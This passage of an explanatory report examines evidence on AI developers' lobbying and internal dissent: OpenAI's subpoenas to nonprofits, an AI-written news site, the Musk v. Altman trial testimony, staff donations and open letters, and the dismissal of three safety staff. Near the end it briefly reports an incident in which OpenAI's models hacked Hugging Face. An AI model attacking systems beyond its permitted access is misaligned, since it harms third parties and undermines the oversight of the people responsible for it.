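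The funder's name mattered because OpenAI had a direct interest in the policy. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were already suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. An organisation that knew OpenAI was paying would have had good reason to read the liability clauses first.

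Nobody has established who left OpenAI's name out of the emails, or whether they meant to mislead. OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's questions when the article appeared.

### An AI-generated news site

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an interview request from "Michael Chen", a reporter for a news site called Acutus. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. Johnston concluded that the reporter was software (*The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, 2026).

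Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through an AI detector, which classed only three as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code supports the finding, as it included a "Generate Story Draft" button and a field for suggesting questions to "the AI interviewer". According to records in the code, someone typically took 44 seconds to get from the first problem flagged by an automated review to the last. About 15 percent of the articles covered AI, and several attacked people who want stricter regulation. For one article, Acutus contacted the business clients of John Sherman, an AI-safety advocate, to ask whether they would keep working with his firm.

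Johnston's evidence about who was behind the site is weaker. It goes like this:

1. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them.
2. Novus lists the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client.
3. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future.

No step involves a payment for an article. Acutus also ran pieces favourable to drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates. That fits a public relations firm with many clients, but makes it harder to say who ordered the pieces on AI. Futurism called the connections "not a smoking gun", and Johnston wrote only that the super PAC "may be" using the site. Later accounts were more definite. The Tech Oversight Project, for example, wrote that Johnston's group had exposed Leading the Future as being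 "behind" the site.

Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known about Acutus and didn't use it, and pointed to a third-party vendor, according to Obsolete. That reply makes some link through a contractor more likely. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported that OpenAI also distanced itself from the site. The accusation against OpenAI also requires a link between the company and the super PAC, but Greg Brockman's donations to the super PAC were personal and OpenAI is not among its listed top donors. Johnston suggests that OpenAI's models may have written the articles, but doesn't show which models did.

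Johnston is also an interested party, having received one of OpenAI's subpoenas the year before. Any visitor to the site could inspect the code, so this matters mainly for the inferences about who paid.

Both sides of the AI debate pay for content that may not look like advocacy. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm funded influencer posts without disclosing the funding, according to the Tech Oversight Project's summary of a WIRED report. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects by content creators, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The institute advertises its programme openly, but viewers may not know which videos it paid for.

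### How to look for a hidden link

- Read the footnotes of an association's letter, which may list its members on that date. If they don't, look for an archived copy of its membership page from the same month. Current pages can mislead, because companies join and leave.
- Search state campaign-finance records for a group's full registered name, which may include its sponsor.
- Look up the group's annual tax return, Form 990. It lists the grants a nonprofit made and its highest-paid contractors, but the public version usually hides its donors. Searching the returns of likely funders for the group's name sometimes gets round this. It won't find a gift that came straight from a company, since companies don't publish their tax returns.
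- Check Google's and Meta's public advertisement libraries to see who paid for a political ad. If the name is unfamiliar, take it back to the campaign and tax records.
- Compare vendors. Public relations firms often publish client lists, and super PACs report whom they paid, although the trail may end at a shell company, as it did with the Delaware firms. Two groups that share a vendor may have nothing else in common, so look for a contract or a payment before saying that one controls the other.

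### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California Assembly, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on several of its critics. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, received one and that Calvin personally received another. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's at dinner time. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man brought legal papers to Johnston's home on 19 August. At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas, according to Particle News, a news summary service.

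*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Johnston said that the company wanted every message and document relating to its governance and investors. Complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee with whom the Midas Project had discussed OpenAI's plan to restructure the relationship between its nonprofit and its business. Particle News also mentions requests for donor information.

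OpenAI said the subpoenas related to its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was challenging the company's departure from its original nonprofit mission. Kwon wrote that Encode had sided with Musk and hadn't "fully disclosed" its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. Kwon called subpoenas a standard way to gather information and published an excerpt that Kwon said showed everything OpenAI had requested.

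Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask it about Musk. That reason applies less well to the other six nonprofits, which had no part in the case. It also doesn't clearly explain the request for Calvin's messages about SB 53, a law that would probably bind Musk's AI company. OpenAI could answer that the messages might reveal Musk's involvement in the campaign, and he had backed SB 1047 the year before. But OpenAI could have tested that theory with a narrower request for communications with Musk or his companies.

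Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked, the answer would have been "man I wish". Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin told Goldman in October that OpenAI had not responded since. OpenAI may have accepted the denial, or it may never have needed the documents much.

Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation, and some OpenAI employees criticised them publicly. Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena is a far greater burden for an organisation with three full-time staff than for a company worth half a trillion dollars. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project after news of the subpoena. Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he didn't want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

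There is no evidence that the subpoenas changed the text of SB 53. Only OpenAI's internal messages or the people involved could show why the company chose those recipients and included the bill in its demands, and therefore whether it meant to weaken the campaign for the bill.

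## Evidence from court exhibits and leaked company documents

Elon Musk's lawsuit, which OpenAI gave as its reason for the subpoenas, went to trial in April 2026 and made many of the company's old emails public, though hardly any of them concern legislation. Internal documents usually become public through disputes over other matters, so readers have to find the few lines about regulation and check who wrote them, when and to whom.

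### How far to trust each kind of document

As evidence of what someone inside a company thought, documents rank roughly as follows, from most to least reliable:

1. Authenticated court exhibits, meaning emails and other records that a witness or the opposing side has accepted as genuine. They preserve what someone wrote at the time, often before anyone expected a trial.
2. Sworn testimony. Lying under oath is a crime, and the other side's lawyers can question the witness. But witnesses often describe events from years earlier, and many have money or a reputation at stake.
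3. Leaked originals. A complete memo is almost as good as an exhibit once the company confirms it, as Anthropic did with its draft bill. Otherwise it could be incomplete or fake.
4. Reports based on unnamed sources. Readers have to rely on the journalist's judgement of people whose jobs and motives they don't know.

A report with unnamed sources becomes more reliable if the company confirms part of it. In 2024, according to The Verge, an OpenAI representative told the Washington Post that squeezing a model's safety tests into one week was "just not the best way to do it". The representative was anonymous too, but had no obvious reason to make the company look worse.

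Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury in Musk's case that lawyers' questions aren't evidence, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sam Altman about former board member Tasha McCauley's accusation that he had created a "toxic culture of lying" at OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Her testimony is weaker than the accusation in Molo's question, because she was passing on what other people had told the board.

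Even a genuine document can mislead when one side has chosen it. Before the trial, OpenAI published some of Musk's emails. In the heading for one from November 2015, it wrote that he had questioned the nonprofit structure. He did question it, but he opened the email with a different complaint, that the new lab should be independent of Y Combinator, which Altman then ran.

### Musk v. Altman and its verdict

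A court could decide Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI without examining what the company wanted from any legislature. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its nonprofit mission to enrich themselves. His two claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the for-profit business unwound and both men removed, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*.

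The judge also kept the trial's subject narrow, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The lack of safety evidence at the trial is therefore a poor guide to what else is in OpenAI's files.

On 18 May the nine-member advisory jury took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The verdict therefore neither confirmed nor rejected the witnesses' testimony about safety. Musk said he would appeal.

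### What the witnesses said about safety

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its preparations for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. She left in 2024 after OpenAI dissolved her team. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She didn't think that model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to have reliable habits before its models became more powerful.

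Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

McCauley, who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, said the board could not trust the information it received from him. Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust, and that he hadn't tried to deceive anyone.

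OpenAI answered the wider charge that it had put profit before safety with testimony from Jeremy Kolter, a current board member and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He said that this had not been his experience and that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. But he joined the board in August 2024, after the India release, so he can't have witnessed it as a member.

The company also attacked Musk's own record. Josh Achiam, its chief futurist, said that Musk had called him a "jackass" in 2018 for objecting to a race towards AGI. Musk admitted under oath that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk. Under cross-examination, Campbell gave a "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. None of this answers Murati's allegation, but it makes Musk a less convincing advocate for safety.

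Several witnesses had money at stake. Achiam's share of OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits who criticised OpenAI's governance, estimated that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000.

Press reports of testimony also need checking against the transcript. TechCrunch reported that Campbell acknowledged OpenAI probably needed a lot of funding to build AGI. The Mendocino Voice reported that she said computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Both reports may be accurate, because building AGI and benefiting humanity are different goals, but each alone gives a different impression of how far she conceded OpenAI's point.

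The testimony on safety reviews is indirectly relevant to legislation because OpenAI's 2022 white paper used the company's own safety practices to argue for lighter duties in the EU. Campbell and Murati testified under oath about one model that was released before its safety review and another that Altman wrongly said could skip review. Their testimony weakens the argument for leaving such reviews to the company, but it doesn't show that the white paper was written with knowledge of any such problem.

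### What the case revealed about regulation

The most direct evidence about regulation is an email more than ten years old. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI" and added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email.

A month later Altman emailed Musk a plan for the new lab, which included a "regulation letter". Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces the email. Altman wanted to release the letter once the lab was under way, with a message that he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

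Altman had already argued in a blog post earlier that year that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI, so his private emails matched his public position. The emails are much weaker evidence about OpenAI's later lobbying. No legislature was considering a bill like SB 1047 in 2015, and Altman was writing to a possible donor who was known to be worried about AI. It was also easy to promise support for "all regulation" when hardly any existed. At most, the emails show that Altman later became more selective about which rules he would support.

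The email doesn't show why Altman timed the letter as he did. He may have been seeking the greater influence over the rules that an existing lab has, or he may simply have wanted people to take the letter seriously.

McCauley made the clearest statement about legislation at the trial. She said that OpenAI's internal governance failures were a reason for stronger government regulation, and that it was "very suboptimal" if "it all comes down to one CEO making those decisions". She saw those failures as a board member, but she left in 2023, so she was not among those who decided what OpenAI would ask for on SB 1047 or SB 53.

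Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). A record of the meeting or another participant's account would help corroborate his testimony. Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024 is better evidence because he publicly took a position on a specific bill.

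Musk had also admitted in a deposition that he complained to White House officials about OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project while working for the government, according to a summary of an Ars Technica report in *Musk v. Altman* (Chaedrol, 2026). A lobbying report could easily miss this kind of influence, but the complaint concerned a competitor's infrastructure and not safety legislation.

Molo also questioned Altman about his May 2023 Senate testimony, in which Altman recommended a licensing agency and said he had no equity in OpenAI. Tech Brew reported that Altman admitted at the trial to an indirect stake through Y Combinator's investment. The omission is a reason to check what he tells legislators about his own interests, but it isn't evidence that he privately opposed licensing.

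Most of the exhibits concern subjects other than lobbying on safety legislation. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the exhibits that the court had released by 1 May, and none of the descriptions mentions SB 1047, SB 53 or the EU AI Act. The table sorts the main material from the case by subject.

| Subject | Material |
|---|---|
| Legislation and regulation | Altman's two emails of 2015; McCauley's call for stronger regulation; Musk's account of meeting Obama |
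| Other dealings with government | Musk's complaint about Stargate; a text in which Mark Zuckerberg told Musk that Meta had written to California's attorney general in support of his lawsuit |
| Safety practices inside OpenAI | Campbell on the India release; Murati on the safety board; Kolter's defence of the company |
| Corporate structure and money | Negotiations in 2017 over who would control a for-profit company; Brockman's journal; Microsoft's investments |
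| Personal trust | Altman's honesty with the board and about his equity; Musk's behaviour towards staff |

Brockman's journal became one of the best-known exhibits because he wrote in 2017 that a change of structure could "take me" to a billion dollars. The entry shows that he was thinking about money, but not which safety rules he would accept. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports a more relevant remark that Brockman made outside the trial, that his increased political spending is related to OpenAI's founding mission. This makes his super PAC donations look less like a private matter, although OpenAI did not make them.

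### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth a great deal of money. The agreement also barred signatories from disclosing that it existed.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then obtained company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. His signature shows that he was in a position to know about this power, but it doesn't prove that he knew, because executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

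OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses, except mutual ones, and said it would not cancel their vested equity.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for whistleblowing. If so, the agreements could have kept safety problems from officials as well as from the public. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure process.

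Like OpenAI, Anthropic had put such promises in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that former employees who had signed such an agreement were free to say so and to raise concerns about safety.

These terms distort the record because they restrict criticism but not praise. If ten safety researchers leave a company and the five who are worried all stay quiet to protect their equity, outsiders hear only from the five who are content. If the agreement is secret, outsiders can't tell that anyone is holding back.

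The people who speak anyway may not be typical either. Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm* says that Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, had "apparently" accepted a penalty to criticise the company. OpenAI says it never imposed one, but anyone who believed the threat would have needed strong feelings, or enough savings, to ignore it. The public record from before May 2024 could therefore contain too few critics and make those it does contain seem unusually alarmed.

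Dropping the terms makes later statements more informative. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's former policy lead, Miles Brundage, had accused the company of rewriting its safety history. Court testimony can also get around such terms, because a private agreement generally can't stop a witness from answering questions under oath.

### The economic research team

In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months, and that the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about harm to workers. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon responded in a message to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems. The company said it had expanded its economic research.

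Cunningham's message is good evidence of his own view, since he put his name to it. The broader claim, that OpenAI was holding back unwelcome results, comes from unnamed sources. An unpublished draft with a manager's reason for rejecting it would be much stronger evidence. The dispute is about research on jobs, so it is relevant to OpenAI's credibility when the company gives lawmakers economic evidence, but it provides almost no evidence of the company's view of rules on catastrophic risk.

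### Leaks from Anthropic, and the near-silence elsewhere

Two leaked messages from Dario Amodei bear on Anthropic's policy positions. In July 2025 Wired published parts of a message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the region, distinguishing between taking money from authoritarian governments and giving them computing power. Someone could reasonably call that distinction convenient. It concerns foreign investment and chips, and does not show what he thought about audits or disclosure.

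The other message dates from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026. Amodei told staff that Anthropic's support for AI regulation was one reason the Trump administration disliked the company. He later apologised for the message's tone. The message matches what Anthropic says in public, and he didn't write it for publication. But many employees joined Anthropic because they care about safety, so he had a reason to stress that support to them too.

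Meta's best-known leak in this field is a set of internal chatbot rules that Reuters published in August 2025. The rules allowed romantic conversations with children, a provision Meta removed after Reuters asked about it. They are important evidence for anyone writing a child-safety law, but they don't show what Meta's staff thought of such laws.

The trial exhibits contain some second-hand evidence about Google. In May 2016, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that keeping AI models closed was wrong. Little or nothing has become public about what people inside Google, Microsoft or xAI think of particular safety bills. The closest evidence from xAI is Musk's admission in court about the risks of for-profit companies, in which he didn't mention any law.

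The public record doesn't show whether this silence means that staff at those companies agree with their employers' lobbying. They may agree, or they may have signed agreements of their own, raised objections only in meetings, or never learned what the lobbyists were asking for. OpenAI looks more divided than Google partly because a wealthy co-founder with a grievance sued it.

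## Evidence from staff: messages, donations, open letters and dismissals

In 2026 some staff objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, and part of the argument took place in writing on the company's messaging service, Slack. A leader who writes to thousands of employees knows the message may leak, so it is less candid than a private email.

### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes strict AI regulation, said Greg and Anna Brockman would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. The money didn't arrive by then or in the following quarter, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

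The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees criticised the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post on the company's political activity on 1 June. The preview suggests that employees were an important part of the post's audience.

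Ten days after OpenAI published the post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly. The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September, five weeks before the midterms.

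Lovely's title credits employees with the reversal. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours stronger regulation, also cited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's message partly supports both accounts, since he cited the effect on staff when explaining himself to them. But he seems to have had doubts of his own. In a May interview he said he didn't agree with all of the network's spending decisions, and by then the payment was already at least a month late. Staff may have been complaining for some time before that, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

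The decision is weak evidence that Brockman changed his mind about regulation. Someone can dislike an advertisement and still want Congress to override state laws, and "at this time" leaves room for a later gift. The decision did cost the network money, as another $25 million would have added about a third to what Leading the Future had raised by March.

### How OpenAI described its link to the network

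In its June post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also wrote that it had no employee-funded political committee and had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. By "campaigns" it presumably meant candidates' campaigns, because in January it had sponsored a California committee on children's AI safety.

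OpenAI had a link to Leading the Future beyond Brockman's money. A company spokesperson told Transformer that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" but had no current involvement. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also reports that Lehane had told journalists he was displeased with some of the network's activities. He said OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

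A spokesperson for Leading the Future said that OpenAI had never funded it and that two people, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, made all its decisions. These statements are all compatible, because a company's lobbyist can advise a super PAC's founders without the company then giving it money or orders. But they don't show what Lehane advised. A message or note from those early conversations would be much better evidence of OpenAI's role than any of the denials.

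OpenAI's spokesperson also said neither the company nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with" Build American AI, the network's dark money group. Transformer quotes someone who calls that group "my crew" and says Leading the Future funds it. If so, some of the Brockmans' $25 million could have reached the group even if neither they nor OpenAI gave to it directly.

### What staff gave to the other side

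*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance. The gifts became public in mid-July, after Brockman had told staff he planned no more donations, so the publicity can't have prompted his decision.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, searched federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for donations by staff of three developers. It found that another $200,000 from an OpenAI employee went to Dream NYC, a group supporting Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Including the gifts to Guardrails Alliance, the total was about $415,000 for groups that favour regulation or backed candidates who do. Staff also gave directly to Bores and to Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who was running for Congress in San Francisco.

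| Employer | To groups | To Bores | To Wiener | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance (7 people); $200,000 to Dream NYC (1) | $86,000 (16) | $93,000 (17) | Fearn; Mission Local |
| Anthropic, without Dario Amodei | $2.2 million to Public First (5); $790,000 to Dream NYC (1) | $254,000 (45) | About $200,000 (34) | Mission Local |
| Google DeepMind | $250,000 to Public First (1) | – | About $19,000 (4) | Mission Local |

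The totals for groups depend on very few people. By Mission Local's figures, at most three employees gave $405,000 of the $415,000 from OpenAI staff. Donations to candidates are a slightly better guide to how widely staff share a view, because federal law caps what one person can give a candidate. But a gift to Wiener may have nothing to do with AI, because he is at least as well known in San Francisco for his work on housing.

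Mission Local found no OpenAI employee whose political giving matched Brockman's $25 million, a sum few people could give. Sam Altman gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who introduced an AI safety bill in 2026, and OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000.

Mission Local says that the Brockmans gave a total of $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. They pledged the same amount to Leading the Future alone, but the total doesn't mean that they paid the second half of that pledge.

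### Searching donations by employer

A federal political committee must ask anyone who gives it more than $200 for their occupation and employer, and it reports the answers to the Federal Election Commission. Anyone can search the commission's website for "OpenAI" in the employer field, set a date range and download the results. Donors name their own employer, and nobody normally checks their answers against a payroll.

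The search can miss people or include the wrong ones in several ways:

- **Late filings.** Mission Local found two OpenAI donors to Guardrails Alliance, while Fearn, following WIRED, counted seven. WIRED had learned of gifts that would appear only in later reports, which probably explains most of the difference.
- **Former staff.** WIRED also names David Farhi, a research manager who left OpenAI in 2025, among the donors. A donation website that had saved an old employer would still list someone like him as current staff.
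- **Spelling.** A search for "OpenAI" may miss "Open AI".
- **Spouses.** Half of the Brockmans' $25 million came from Anna Brockman. A search for OpenAI employees could easily miss it.
- **Parent companies.** A Google DeepMind researcher may write "Google", an employer with far more people who have nothing to do with frontier models.
- **Nonprofits.** Gifts to a dark money group such as Public First Action don't appear at all.

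A reader can correct some of these errors by searching for several spellings and checking the largest donors against LinkedIn or a company page. The search still misses small gifts made directly to committees, which don't have to itemise them, so the results over-represent people who can afford to give more.

### Three open letters

Staff donations rarely show which rule a donor wants. Open letters are often more specific, although the letter with the most signatures contained the most limited demands.

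| Letter | Who signed | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind | Companies should protect staff who raise concerns from retaliation and relax broad confidentiality agreements |
| SB 1047, September 2024 | More than a hundred current and former employees of several developers | Governor Newsom should sign the bill |
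| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 employees of frontier developers on the first day | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development |

The first letter appeared on 4 June 2024 (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). Vox had revealed OpenAI's exit agreements shortly before. The signatories said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

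Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. That is a fair reason not to treat the letter as proof of any particular danger. But the signatories' main complaint was that they weren't free to give details, so the lack of detail doesn't count against them.

The SB 1047 letter is the best evidence of a split over legislation, because it named a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. But it doesn't show how common support for the bill was inside any of the three companies. The signatories included former employees, who may have left partly because they disagreed, so dividing the number of signatories by a company's headcount wouldn't measure support among its current staff.

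*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) includes only current employees as signatories, which makes it easier to compute the share of each company's staff who signed. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Andrew Trask, who compared signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of staff on LinkedIn. Trask found 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8 percent), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 from Google (1.9 percent).

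The 1.9 percent figure for Google includes signatures from across the company, such as one from a security officer at Google Cloud, but the headcount of about 10,000 matches Google DeepMind alone. The true share for DeepMind is therefore lower. OpenAI's share rose a little after the first day. The three safety employees whom the company later dismissed put the final number of signatures at 394, which would be 3.8 percent of the same headcount.

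Signatures kept arriving and reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). akrolsmir (2026) counted 62 signatures from Meta in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list. A Microsoft employee also signed. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

### What a signature meant at each company

Anthropic employees who signed the letter were agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also signed it, and with the company, which endorsed it. On 4 June, Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's high share of signatures probably reflects the company's position as well as its employees' concern.

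OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, and the company said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The 350 signatures from its staff are therefore not evidence of a revolt, but they do show that many employees were willing to be associated with a possible slowdown a year after OpenAI's president began funding a network opposed to strict regulation.

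Meta is the clearest case of internal disagreement. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a statement opposing the letter the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, had signed the letter. Meta has supported a moratorium on state AI laws and called for a pause on new European ones, so Zhao's signature shows that at least one of its senior researchers takes the risks more seriously than its lobbying suggests.

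But the letter doesn't mention state laws, preemption, audits or liability. A signatory could support the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's leaked draft or almost no domestic rules. The personal comments show how much the wording left open. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, was proud to have signed but said, "I'm not in favor of stopping."

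### Staff who defend the company

Some OpenAI employees signed because they thought the letter matched the company's position. Jason Wolfe wrote that he strongly agreed with OpenAI's statement that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes instead of being left to individual developers. He also wanted more domestic transparency about training and internal use of models. Dean Ball, who now runs the company's work on "strategic futures", called it negligent not to have a plan for slowing down, although he didn't know whether anyone would need one.

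The same person can defend OpenAI on one subject and criticise it on another, as Joshua Achiam has. Classing him as either a dissenter or a loyalist would lose most of what makes his testimony useful. In October 2025, when he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, he publicly criticised the subpoenas to nonprofits and wrote that doing so might put his career at risk. In 2026 he testified for the company against Elon Musk, and he later signed the letter on pacing.

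Kwon, by contrast, defended the subpoenas. His defence is weaker evidence of his personal view because explaining the company's strategy is his job. He may still have believed what he said, and no public evidence shows that he privately disagreed.

### Do staff change what OpenAI asks for?

In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. Curi cites OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit law and its very late support for a California bill on independent auditing. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers, who are scarce enough to command pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

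A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI has "a lot of debate" but bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology. Other causes are also plausible. AI had become less popular, safety incidents had multiplied, and executives increasingly treated some regulation as inevitable and tried to shape it. All of these pushed in the same direction as the researchers. An internal draft that OpenAI changed after staff objected would help separate the researchers' influence from these other causes.

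Policymakers complained to Axios that AI companies oppose proposals at some points and support them at others. These reversals can look like duplicity from outside, but the staff account also suggests that some of OpenAI's happened because the people deciding the company's position lost an argument with their own researchers. One source close to the administration said the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

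### The three dismissals

In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

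OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, but did not disclose its specific reasons for the dismissals (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

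On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Together with their posts on X, it gives a separate account for each:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
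- **Wang** said that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, and IT had failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", which means that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the text it produces while it works. The letter states that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

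The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. They mentioned rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised that accusation with them.

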